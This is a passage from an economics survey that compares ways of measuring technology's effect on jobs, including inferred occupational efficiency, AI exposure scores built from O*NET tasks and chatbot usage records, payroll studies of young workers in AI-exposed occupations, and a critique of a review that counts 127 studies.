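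Part of the fall could come from changes in who does the work. An expanding occupation may have to take on less able people, which lowers average efficiency even if technology does not get worse. Economists call this selection. In a shrinking occupation, the people who stay may be the best at the job, so selection would also exaggerate the gains of routine workers.

If the average ability of abstract workers fell by 10%, their inferred efficiency would be 10% too low. To explain the whole decline in high-skilled services, their average ability would have had to fall by three-quarters, which is not credible. When Bárány and Siegel allowed for education, experience, sex and race, the decline hardly changed, at 2.5% a year. They cannot correct for ability that the census does not record, but in earlier work they found that selection between sectors explained only about 10% of sectors' productivity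 growth.

A more serious objection is that the tasks within an occupation change. A nurse in 2017 did different things from a nurse in 1960, and perhaps more time-consuming ones. Technology can also change how much of an occupation's work a product needs, which Acemoglu and Restrepo describe as a change in task content. In a production function, this changes the weight on routine work, which enters the equations only in combination with efficiency. In the example, either a 2.44-fold gain in routine efficiency at constant weights or a 45% fall in the relative weight on routine work, with no change in anyone's efficiency, fits the fall from 40 to 28 workers exactly.

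Bárány and Siegel reply that the two changes have the same implications in their model, so the employment effects they calculate are correct either way. That is a good answer for predicting employment, but it does not show whether technology made routine workers better at their work or did the work for them, because the data fit both accounts equally well.

The last objection is that the 2020 paper leaves out capital, although most people who worry about technology have machines in mind. Bárány and Siegel show that if capital combines with labour as a whole, the formula for relative efficiency within a sector does not change. The 2019 paper includes capital and still finds efficiency falling in some combinations, so leaving it out cannot fully explain such declines.

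However, the 2019 paper counts only information equipment and software as capital that competes directly with routine workers. Industrial machinery falls into the other category, which is assumed to affect all occupations alike. A welding robot therefore still raises the measured efficiency of the remaining welders, as the machines do in the example's goods industry.

### Rating occupations and solving for skills

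Other economists avoid some of these problems by using evidence other than pay data. Goos and colleagues studied 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010 and measured how exposed each occupation is to technology before looking at its employment. They used ratings from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, an American government guide to what each job involves. An occupation's routineness is the logarithm of its routine-task rating minus the logarithms of its abstract and manual ratings. Jobs that involve much record-keeping or repetitive handwork score high, while those that involve much planning or physical coordination score low.

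A separate score, based on the judgement of trained coders, measures how easily firms could move each occupation abroad. The scores were checked against 460 news reports of European companies relocating work. The occupations could be identified in 415 of these reports, and the coders' scores predicted these cases better than the alternatives did.

The model explains much of the growth of high-paid and low-paid jobs relative to middle-paid ones, both within and between industries. An earlier version, Goos, Manning and Salomons (2011), found that routine-replacing technology was the most important cause, that offshoring also contributed, and that shifts in demand between products reduced the effect of both.

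The ratings are not derived from employment, so they cannot reflect it the way an inferred efficiency does. But they describe the job rather than technology's effect on it, so anything else that hurt routine jobs in those years would be counted as an effect of technology. The scores for automation and offshoring also have a correlation of 0.46. Clerks and machine operators are easy to automate and to offshore, so separating the two causes depends on the occupations where the scores differ.

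Lee and Shin chose the efficiency growth of each occupation so that their model of the whole economy matched the data. In the model, progress in middle-skill occupations moves workers into lower-skilled jobs, higher-skilled jobs and management. Sectors that rely more on middle-skill workers change faster, and their TFP rises as a result. This is a reason not to treat TFP and occupational efficiency as independent evidence. The same change can appear as an efficiency gain for routine workers in one study and as a TFP gain for manufacturing in another, and a researcher who found that both predicted job losses would then be counting the same effect twice.

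Aum, Lee and Shin added computers to a model of this kind. They concluded that the spread of computers and the rising efficiency of routine jobs were separate causes of the recent slowdown in productivity growth, and that differences in TFP between sectors mattered little. Bárány and Siegel, using a model with similar components, found that differences between sectors were essential. A major difference in method is that Aum and colleagues fitted a limited set of growth rates to the data, whereas Bárány and Siegel solved for every sector and occupation separately.

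Efficiency can also be inferred for groups other than occupations, such as education levels. Reshef (2013), in *Is Technological Change Biased Towards the Unskilled in Services?*, divided American workers by education and fitted a two-sector model to data for 1963–2005. In services that employ many skilled people, efficiency grew more slowly for college graduates than for less educated workers, while in the rest of the economy it grew faster for graduates. Reshef links the result for those services to less educated workers there moving into computer-using occupations to a greater extent than graduates did.

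This matches the poor efficiency growth that Bárány and Siegel find for abstract workers in high-skilled services, which lends the result some support. But both papers infer efficiency from a model, and output is hardest to measure in high-skilled services, so they may share an error.

In *Estimating the Nature of Technological Change*, Cavounidis, Dicandia and colleagues infer the productivity of skills instead. Their example is the IBM Selectric, an electric typewriter introduced in 1961. It made typing faster for everyone who typed, from secretaries to economics professors, without replacing typists or favouring the highly educated. In their model, each worker divides a fixed amount of learning among several skills and then takes a job that uses them.

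The model separates two kinds of change that the occupational formula combines. If firms automate or offshore part of an occupation's output, fewer people work in it, but those who remain do the job as before. In the paper's example, lower demand for horseshoes changes how many people shoe horses, "not how they shoe them". If a skill becomes more productive, both the number of workers and the way they work change. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know what people do within each occupation at different dates. Cavounidis and colleagues take this from successive editions of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for 1960, 1971 and 1983.

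They then compare employment growth across occupations by the skills they use. They assume that an occupation shrinks when its main skills become more productive, because customers cannot easily replace the work of plumbers with that of secretaries. Employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely on finger dexterity than in jobs that rely on abstract skills, so they conclude that productivity grew faster for finger dexterity than for abstract skills. Like Bárány and Siegel's, this conclusion depends on the elasticity of substitution between occupations being below one.

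They also find that changes in skills within occupations can be much larger than the changes caused by people moving between them. This strengthens the objection about changing tasks, because calculating the efficiency of "routine workers" over 57 years means comparing groups that did different work. Their own estimates account for demand shifts that affect a whole industry, but not for robots that replace one occupation within it. They argue that this matters little for the 1960s and 1970s, but that a study of a later period would need a measure of robot adoption.

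Caunedo, Jaume and Keller (2023), in *Occupational Exposure to Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, come closer to observing the technology by measuring the tools that each occupation uses and how quickly those tools improve. They also estimate how easily tools can replace workers in each occupation, and find that differences in this elasticity matter more for workers' exposure than differences in how fast the tools improved. This is a problem for the formula, which applies one elasticity to every pair of occupations and assigns everything else to efficiency. Two occupations whose tools improved equally could lose very different numbers of workers, and the difference would appear in the formula as a difference in technology.

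## What do direct measures of AI in occupations add?

Economists can calculate an occupation's efficiency only after pay and employment have changed. For AI, they can also measure directly which tasks the technology could do, which tasks people already use it for, how much time that saves and which firms have adopted it. These measures do not come from employment data, so researchers can compare them with employment without using the same data on both sides of the comparison.

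### From tasks to a score

Most of the scores start from O*NET, an American government database that lists the tasks of about 800 occupations. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock rated those tasks by whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time they take. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score, which they call exposure, is the average over its tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 both rated the tasks and largely agreed. Exposure includes any large time saving, whether it helps workers or makes them unnecessary.

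People may not use AI for everything it could do. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes data on actual use in its Anthropic Economic Index. Software matches anonymised conversations with Claude to the O*NET tasks they most resemble and labels them as automation, where Claude does the task for the user, or augmentation, where the two work on it together. In 2026 the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory turned these records into a score called observed exposure. A task counts only if people use Claude for it often enough at work and Eloundou and colleagues rated it as one that a model could speed up. Automation counts in full, augmentation counts half, and tasks that take up more of the working day have more weight.

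Suppose the 40 routine workers in the goods industry are all order clerks with the same five tasks.

| Task | Share of working time | Rating of what AI could do | Observed use | Time saved on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' emails | 30% | 1 | 1 (automation) | 50% |
| Writing letters and reports | 20% | 1 | 0.5 (augmentation) | 25% |
| Entering orders | 20% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking invoices | 20% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
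| Handling post and parcels | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Whole occupation** | | **0.6** | **0.4** | **20%** |

The rating score is the unweighted average of the five ratings. The other two results weight each task by its share of working time, so observed exposure is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.4. The scores of 0.6 and 0.4 only rank the clerks against other occupations, but the 20% is the share of labour saved. If the clerks had the same work to do and no new tasks, 32 of them could do the work of 40.

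Observed use is far below what the ratings suggest is possible. In computing and mathematical occupations, the rating score is 94% but observed exposure is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, while 30% of American workers have none because their tasks hardly appear in the records. Authorising drug refills has the highest possible rating, yet Anthropic has not observed Claude doing it. The ratings reflect what language models could do in early 2023, so some tasks rated 0 are probably feasible now.

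Estimates of time saved vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Experiments compare how long people take on a single task with and without the tool, and Acemoglu's forecast of AI's effect on TFP used an average saving of 27% from such experiments. Surveys cover the whole working week. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbot users in Denmark reported saving 3% of their time on average. Both figures could be right, since a 27% saving on tasks that take up a ninth of someone's working time is a 3% saving overall.

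### Young workers in exposed jobs

The study that has attracted the most attention, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records from ADP, a company that processes wages for other firms. It follows 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' score.

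Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the group most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, while departures fell in both exposed and less exposed jobs.

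The usage records also show how people use AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues included automation, augmentation and total use in the same regression, employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automation. Augmentation had no clear relationship with employment for young workers and a small positive one for workers over 40. Few rival explanations predict this pattern. For example, there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would hurt jobs where people delegate to Claude more than jobs where they work alongside it.

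Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and two of their own checks weaken a causal reading. They find a gap of 18 percentage points for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points, and in a second sample it falls to 6 points and is no longer statistically significant. This control may remove the effect of a separate problem facing graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, but it may also remove part of AI's effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

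The other check concerns timing. Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to the others during the pandemic, up to mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The decline therefore began more than two years before ChatGPT was released. A simple return to normal would explain it only until late 2022, when the exposed occupations were back at their pre-pandemic position. They have since lost about another 17 points.

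Government records show a similar decline. In *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) used administrative data on American workers and measured exposure for each industry in each state. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed fifth of these state-industry groups and was stable in less exposed industries. Hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. Few firms can have built the technology into their work that quickly, so some employers may have been reacting to expectations, or to something else. Tucker estimates that changes in interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline by mid-2025. Iscenko and Millet give interest rates a larger role. In their study, described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's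 release, as interest rates rose.

The 19% figure probably doesn't apply to the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13% in the ADP data but only 2% in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 23% and 21%. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs did slightly worse in the ADP data and much better in the survey. The Census Bureau changed the survey's population weights in 2024, which particularly affected this sector, so neither source is clearly right about it.

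### Why studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between American studies arises because they cover different age groups. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the shares of workers in occupations with high, medium and low exposure hardly changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. That is compatible with the payroll results, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample and only some of them are in exposed jobs. The shortfall in their employment therefore equals about 1% of all employment in the sample.

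Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Anthropic's economists found no significant rise in unemployment among people in exposed occupations, including young people. But they also found that the rate at which workers aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Unemployment statistics classify people by their last job. A graduate who wants to be a programmer but has only worked in a café counts as an unemployed café worker, so a fall in entry-level hiring of programmers can leave programmers' unemployment rate unchanged.

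Danish evidence raises a harder problem, because it includes data on which firms have adopted AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release and found no effect on earnings or hours. Their estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%.

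Employment of young Danes in exposed occupations also declined, so the pattern is not unique to the United States. But young workers' employment did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. If AI were directly causing the decline, it would probably be larger where employers had adopted AI.

This could still be consistent with a role for AI, for several reasons. About 40% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used them at work, so the comparison is between workplaces with more and less AI use. Adopters may also take business from other firms, as French robot buyers did, and firms that have not adopted AI may hold off hiring because they expect to adopt it. The records end in December 2024, when the tools were much less capable. In the ADP data, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers has since grown from 13%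 to about 20%. It is also possible that most of the decline has a different cause.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) reached the opposite result for American firms, using résumés and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for an "AI integrator", someone to build AI into its operations. From early 2023, employment of junior workers fell sharply at adopters relative to other firms, mainly through slower hiring, while employment of senior workers kept rising.

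The measure of adoption probably explains a good part of the difference. A firm that recruits specialists to install AI has adopted it more fully than one that encourages its staff to use a chatbot. But such firms are also unusual in other ways, and many may have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors in 2023. Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub Copilot largely avoids this problem by using the timing of contract reviews, and it also finds lower hiring at adopters. There is therefore a fairly good case that AI reduces hiring at firms that adopt it heavily, at least for technical workers, but whether this explains the national fall in young people's employment is much less certain.

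### Different scores, the same workers

Scores that rate what AI could do agree closely with each other. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between a score for language models and an older one by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, who surveyed about 2,000 online workers on how various uses of AI relate to the abilities that jobs require. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Its scores have a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with Eloundou and colleagues' score, depending on which of three models rates the tasks. But in work by Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico, described in Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, scores changed substantially with the model used to rate the tasks.

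Ratings of AI exposure agree less with data on usage. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.64 across 756 occupations between Eloundou and colleagues' score and Anthropic's observed exposure. This correlation overstates how well independent measures would agree, because Anthropic uses Eloundou and colleagues' ratings to calculate observed exposure.

Three studies changed the exposure score while keeping the workers and the method the same, which isolates the effect of the measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other scores, including Felten and colleagues' and one based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant (not GitHub Copilot). With each score, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed group after November 2022, while it grew in the least exposed groups.

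*AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) applied five scores of AI exposure to the same American household survey. One, by Michael Webb, measures the overlap in wording between AI patents and descriptions of each occupation's tasks. On Felten and colleagues' score, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and early 2025. Rates of leaving the labour force and changing occupation did not suggest displacement either. On two of the five scores, both based on a language model's ratings of tasks, unemployment did rise faster for the most exposed workers than for everyone else, by 0.2 and 0.3 points. These differences are small. However, the data end in 2025, and the gap for young workers in the ADP data has widened since.

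Estimates based on usage records are less stable. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) ran the same regression with each of ten scores derived from records of Claude and Microsoft Copilot use, on 13.1 million observations from the American Community Survey for 2015 to 2024. With every score, estimated employment fell after 2022 in more exposed occupations, but the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. With the observed exposure score, one standard deviation more exposure reduced employment by 0.14 percentage points.

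Yin and Ogut then changed only the source of the conversations used in that score. With conversations from Claude's consumer service, higher exposure was associated with lower employment. With conversations from business customers who connect their own software to Claude, the estimate was positive but not statistically significant. The model and classification method were the same, so the difference must come from who the users were and what they did. Computing and mathematical workers hold 3.4% of American jobs, but their occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations and 52% of business ones. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and account for 0.7% of conversations.

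Yin and Ogut replaced each occupation's share of conversations with its share of employment, which cut the estimate for observed exposure from 0.14 points to 0.01 and the Microsoft Copilot estimate from 0.19 to 0.11. They conclude that much of the apparent effect reflects who uses the product. However, the correction gives large occupations high scores, putting customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers at the top of the ranking. The estimates may therefore have fallen partly because the correction removed real information about AI.

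The result for young people holds under a different exposure score in the ADP data but not in this survey. Yin and Ogut find that, among workers under 25, employment is higher in more exposed occupations when exposure is measured by observed exposure, and lower when it is measured by the Microsoft Copilot score. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only a small gap in the same survey, so the sign may depend on the score mainly because there was little effect to find in that survey by 2024.

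### What the scores leave out

An exposure score does not include the cost of the tool or how customers respond when prices fall. In the example, a free tool that let the firms cut eight clerks would lower unit cost by 6.7%, while one that cost as much as those clerks' wages would not lower it. The clerks' scores would be 0.6 and 0.4 in both cases, but TFP growth would differ. Input-output tables would then show whether final demand for goods had grown.

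The scores also leave out links between industries. An AI subscription is a purchased service, so when goods firms buy one, their services coefficient in an input-output table rises. The Leontief inverse then includes the jobs at the software company and its suppliers, which a clerk's score does not cover.

A researcher with data on goods firms alone could also easily blame AI for jobs lost to outsourcing, because outsourcing cuts the goods industry's routine jobs almost as much as automation does and the clerks' exposure score is the same in both cases. If all 6.4 new service jobs were also routine, routine employment across the whole economy would fall by only 5. Using economy-wide occupation totals would therefore reduce the error, and checking TFP, which does not change under outsourcing, would reveal it.

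Neither TFP nor input-output tables can show whether AI replaces workers or helps them. The labels in the usage records come closer to showing this, but they describe how someone used Claude in a conversation, and the effect on jobs depends on what the employer does next. A programmer who keeps full control of the work may still finish it fast enough that the firm hires one fewer person, while someone who has Claude write a whole report may spend the time saved on other work. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other tasks.

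The scores omit new tasks because O*NET lists what people already do. Humlum and Vestergaard asked about new tasks directly and found that about 8% of chatbot users whose employers had done nothing to promote AI had taken some on because of it, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. The share was about 17% where employers had promoted it. This is reinstatement in the narrow sense that Acemoglu and Restrepo use, and so far it has happened within existing jobs, with no measurable change in hours or pay.

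## Does the choice of measure change whether studies find that technology replaces workers?

The three measures give different results for the two-industry economy even when calculated from the same accounts. The table's Leontief inverse column shows the change in the service output needed, directly and through suppliers, for each unit of goods sold to final buyers. The output needed starts at 0.208.

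| | TFP growth, goods | Change in the Leontief inverse | Relative efficiency of routine workers (η = 0.6) | Total jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 2% | 0 | × 2.44 | 12 |
| Outsourcing | 0 | +53% | × 2.44 | 4.6 |
| Neutral | 2% | −2% | no change | 1.5 |

TFP cannot separate automation from the neutral improvement, occupational efficiency cannot separate automation from outsourcing, and the Leontief inverse misses automation altogether.

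Three researchers who each used one measure to study the outsourcing case would reach different conclusions, even though all their calculations were correct. The one using TFP would find no technical change and look for another cause of the job losses. The one using the Leontief inverse would conclude that new techniques created 7.5 jobs. The one using occupational efficiency would conclude that technology replaced about 11 routine workers.

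If they studied automation instead, researchers using TFP and researchers using occupational efficiency would both see technology improve while jobs disappeared. Studies based on these two measures should therefore tend to agree where firms automate and disagree where they outsource. A researcher with both measures could tell all three cases apart, because each case has a different pair of figures.

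Published studies also differ in their countries, periods and methods, so when they disagree, the measure may not be the reason.

### A count of 127 studies

Hötte and colleagues compared technology measures across 127 published studies. They searched the Web of Science, a database of academic journals, for work published between 1988 and April 2021 that mentioned technology together with labour or employment in its title, abstract or keywords. Six researchers screened the 8,748 results. Two judged each result independently, and a third settled serious disagreements. The three authors then divided the remaining 252 studies among themselves and kept those that examined the effect of technological change on employment, used data and covered at least one rich country after the 1980s.

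The studies fall into five groups by how they measured technology: information and communication technology (ICT), such as spending on computers; robots; surveys that ask firms whether they have introduced new products or processes; "TFP-style" measures inferred from production functions; and other measures, including patents, research spending and automation-risk scores.

They then labelled each study's finding on the replacement effect. "Support" means that the data showed the effect, and "depends" that it varied, for example between industries or types of worker. "Weak" means that it was negligible or statistically doubtful, and "no support" that it was insignificant or in the opposite direction. Where a study reported on total employment, they labelled the net effect in a similar way.

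| Measure of technology | Studies that support replacement | Net effect on jobs positive | Net effect negative | Net effect mixed or weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP-style | 13 of 17 (76%) | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Robots | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| ICT | 23 of 37 (62%) | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| Innovation surveys | 3 of 12 (25%) | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Residual group | 22 of 30 (73%) | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| **All studies** | **69 of 103 (67%)** | **26** | **16** | **47** |

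The groups add up to more than the totals because some studies use two kinds of measure. The 2022 draft and the published article give the same counts.

If the counts are taken at face value, the measure matters a good deal. TFP-style studies are the only group in which negative results outnumber positive ones, so someone who read only those would probably conclude that technology reduces employment. Someone who read only innovation surveys would doubt that technology replaces workers. Hötte and colleagues suggest that new jobs in services may not fully make up for the jobs that rising productivity removes.

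Part of the gap for innovation surveys comes from the detail they record. Seven of the 12 survey-based studies carry the label "depends", often because new products and new processes had different effects. New products mostly add jobs, while the evidence on new processes is mixed. A study based on TFP cannot separate these effects, because TFP combines both kinds of innovation in one number.

### What the groups contain

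The five groups don't match the three measures compared here. The TFP-style group includes studies of TFP, labour productivity and changes in the elasticity of substitution. Chang and Hong found that replacing TFP with labour productivity changed the sign of the employment effect in most manufacturing industries, so two studies in this group could get different results only because they use different measures.

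Studies using input-output methods appear in at least three of the groups. *Jobs for the Skilled*, which used British input-output data, is one of the 13 TFP-style studies that support replacement. A 1994 study of German robots by Dietmar Edler and Tatjana Ribakova, which used an input-output model, is in the robot group. The study by Reijnders and de Vries is in the residual group.

The residual group also contains seven studies whose measures, according to Hötte and colleagues, range from the Leontief inverse to occupational efficiency. They count all seven as support for replacement and say that all suggest technology lowers the relative demand for unskilled or routine workers. That summary fits some of the papers better than others.

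It fits Reijnders and de Vries, who found that technology within supply chains mainly removed routine jobs. It only partly fits Reshef, who found that in services employing many skilled people, efficiency grew faster for less educated workers than for graduates. It fits Alan Manning's 2004 paper even less well. Elsewhere in the review, Hötte and colleagues cite that paper for the idea that well-paid workers buy more services and so raise the demand for low-skilled labour, and they label its net effect on employment positive.

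The remaining papers vary just as much. Samanta Padalino and Marco Vivarelli studied how closely employment followed economic growth in the G7 countries, using neither the Leontief inverse nor occupational efficiency. They found a negative relationship in manufacturing but not in the whole economy. Hoskins's two papers are about the skill mix of British employment, not its total, yet the review labels the 2002 paper's net employment effect negative. Rafa Madariaga's study of the Spanish boom covers both sectors and occupations, and the review labels its net effect "depends".

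Leaving out all seven would reduce support for replacement in the residual group only from 22 of 30 studies to 15 of 23. But the count provides very little evidence about the Leontief inverse or occupational efficiency. None of the 127 studies infers a separate efficiency for each occupation from pay, as the papers by Bárány and Siegel and by Lee and Shin do.

### Firms and industries

The measure of technology and the level of analysis tend to go together. Of the 17 studies that use innovation surveys, 13 follow firms, because firms answer the surveys. Only one of the 18 TFP-style studies uses firm data. A difference in findings between these groups may therefore be a difference between firms and industries.

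The 2022 draft by Hötte and colleagues lists the measure, level of analysis and findings for every study, so readers can separate the effect of the measure from that of the level of analysis. The table shows how many studies support replacement.

| Measure of technology | Studies with data on firms or workers | Studies of industries, regions or countries only |
|---|---|---|
| TFP-style | 0 of 1 | 13 of 16 |
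| Robots | 2 of 2 | 11 of 13 |
| ICT | 6 of 12 | 17 of 25 |
| Innovation surveys | 2 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Residual group | 5 of 7 | 17 of 23 |
| **All studies** | **15 of 31 (48%)** | **54 of 72 (75%)** |

The choice of measure makes little difference among studies of industries, regions or countries. Apart from the two innovation studies, the share that find technology replaces workers ranges from 68% for ICT to 85% for robots. Studies with data on firms or workers support replacement much less often. This holds when the innovation surveys are excluded, with support in 13 of 21 studies of firms or workers compared with 53 of 70 studies of industries, regions or countries.

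The net effects show the same pattern. Studies with data on firms or workers found 11 positive effects and 3 negative ones, while the others found 15 positive and 13 negative. One would expect this if firms that adopt new technology take business from rivals, as the French firms that bought robots did.

The low support in innovation surveys is therefore probably due in part to who answers them. Only two of the surveys with findings on replacement cover anything broader than firms, which is too few to estimate how large that part is.

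### Thirteen studies of net employment

The negative balance for TFP-style studies depends on very few papers. Across all 89 studies, 18% found a negative result. If every study had that same chance, five or more out of 13 would find a negative result about 7% of the time.

Some of the five labels are also debatable. The label for Autor and Salomons fits their industry result but not their estimate that TFP growth raised total employment. If it were changed to positive, the balance would be two positive and four negative, and a result at least that negative would occur by chance about 16% of the time.

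Two other studies, one by Karl Whelan and one by Hyeon-seung Huh and David Kim, examine how hours worked respond to productivity shocks over the business cycle. That debate concerns the first year or two after an improvement, and Basu and colleagues found that the early fall in hours reverses within a few years.

Robert Dixon and G.-C. Lim examine why labour's share of income has fallen in the United States. That share can fall without a fall in employment. Two other studies of the 16 labelled negative, both in the residual group, also examine labour's share. In the last of the five, Po-Chi Chen and Ming-Miin Yu estimate whether technical change saves labour or capital in 99 countries.

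Excluding the two business-cycle studies and the one on labour's share, and counting Autor and Salomons as positive, would leave the TFP-style group with two positive results, one negative and seven mixed or weak. The positive evidence is no stronger than the negative, because the only study that the review labels positive is about the elasticity of substitution. These studies do not establish whether measuring technology by productivity makes a study more likely to find a negative net effect.

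Some of the labels are wrong. The draft lists the net effect in a 2012 paper by Almut Balleer as negative and the one in a 2008 paper by Roberto Samaniego as positive, but the published article describes the first as positive and the second as negative. The swap doesn't change the totals, but a single wrong label is enough to matter in a group of 13.

### Counting studies and counting jobs

The review's main conclusion is that technology creates more jobs than it replaces. It bases this on the number of studies that support each effect, with 64 for reinstatement, 23 for real income and 69 for replacement. A VoxEU column by the same economists concluded that fears of mass technological unemployment have no empirical foundation.

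Counting the studies that find job gains and losses cannot show whether more jobs were created than lost. With outsourcing in the two-industry economy, a study of goods firms would find 11 jobs lost and a study of service firms would find 6.4 gained. The count would be one study on each side, although the economy had lost 4.6 jobs. Hötte and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot systematically compare the sizes of the effects because the studies are too different.

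Counts also depend on how precise the studies are. Suppose that technology reduces employment by 2% in every industry. If studies estimate this effect with a standard error of 1 percentage point, about half will find a statistically significant fall. If the standard error is 2 points, only about one in six will. Under the review's rules, most of the less precise studies would be rated "weak" or "no support", even though the true effect is the same.

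Under these labels, a study can easily count as support for both replacement and reinstatement. Reinstatement requires only that demand rise for one group of workers, and a change in relative demand counts as suggestive evidence of either effect. In the example, automation cuts routine workers in goods from 40 to 28 and leaves the other 20 in place, so the number of other workers per routine worker rises from 0.5 to 0.71. That rise could count as evidence of reinstatement even though the goods industry hired nobody. If goods firms had instead hired eight more non-routine workers and dismissed nobody, the ratio would have risen to 0.7, which could count as evidence of replacement under the same rule.

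The evidence for the real income effect in TFP-style studies is partly circular. Five of the six studies that examine the effect support it, four of them because they found higher productivity. But these studies also use rising productivity as their evidence that technology has improved, so they have not tested whether technology raises productivity. Hötte and colleagues note this overlap. Across all groups of studies, 23 of the 33 on real income look at productivity and only 3 look at prices, which would show whether customers benefited from lower costs.

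Journals are also more likely to publish significant results. Hötte and colleagues argue that this should not bias the comparison, because the share of supporting studies is similar for the replacement, reinstatement and real income effects, at 67%, 81% and 70%. But similar shares do not show that the bias is similar, since nobody knows what the shares would be if every result had been published. Restricting the review to the 79 studies in higher-ranked journals barely changed the results, but that does not account for unpublished work.

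### Combining the estimates

A meta-analysis combines studies' estimates instead of counting studies. On this subject, the estimates are usually elasticities, the percentage change in employment associated with a 1% change in the measure of technology.

Ugur, Awaworyi Churchill and Solomon (2018), in *Technological Innovation and Employment in Derived Labour Demand Models*, combined 570 estimates from 35 studies of employers' demand for labour. In an earlier version, Ugur and colleagues reported that the average effect of innovation on employment was positive but small, with signs of publication bias. Ugur and Mitra (2017) reported that over 75% of the variation between the estimates came from differences between studies rather than chance.

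Some of that variation comes from statistical method. According to Ugur and colleagues, simple regressions overstated the effect of innovation on jobs, while methods that use changes over time understated it. When the average effect is small, these errors can easily change whether a study finds that innovation adds or removes jobs.

Terzidis, Brakman and Ortega-Argiles (2019) covered 91 studies of high-income countries in *Labour Markets, Trade and Technological Progress*, a working paper last updated in 2023. They found that technology and trade both had positive average effects on wages and employment, though the results varied with the period, sector, country and method. They also warned that offshoring is difficult to distinguish from automation.

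In *Unpacking the Nexus*, a newer analysis limited to employment, Terzidis, Brakman and colleagues (2025) used 397 technology estimates from 37 studies. They fitted models with every combination of study characteristics to calculate how likely each characteristic was to help explain the estimates. Elasticities were lowest for medium-skilled workers. They were 0.049 higher for high-skilled workers and 0.025 higher for low-skilled workers. Whether a study used firm or industry data almost certainly mattered too, which fits the pattern in the review by Hötte and colleagues.

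The kind of technology made less difference, with estimates for product innovation only 0.01 higher than those for process innovation. Studies that also included a measure of trade produced estimates 0.044 higher than studies that did not. That difference is large relative to the median estimates, which are 0.049 for low-skilled workers, −0.072 for medium-skilled workers and 0.016 for high-skilled workers.

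Terzidis and colleagues interpret the effect of including trade as a sign that trade and technology complement each other. Another possible explanation is that studies without trade data count jobs that moved abroad as lost to technology, which would make technology's effect on employment look worse than it is.

They also calculate a "best practice" estimate, the elasticity they would expect an ideal study to find. By this estimate, technology raises the employment of both low-skilled and high-skilled workers. The method is sensitive to how an ideal study is defined, because it sets each desirable feature to its highest value in the sample. For trade, one such feature is the journal's impact factor, which measures how often its articles are cited. The highest impact factor is 23.76 and each point lowers the estimated effect of trade by 0.017, so this feature alone lowers it by 0.40, about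 four times the gap of 0.095 between low-skilled and medium-skilled workers.

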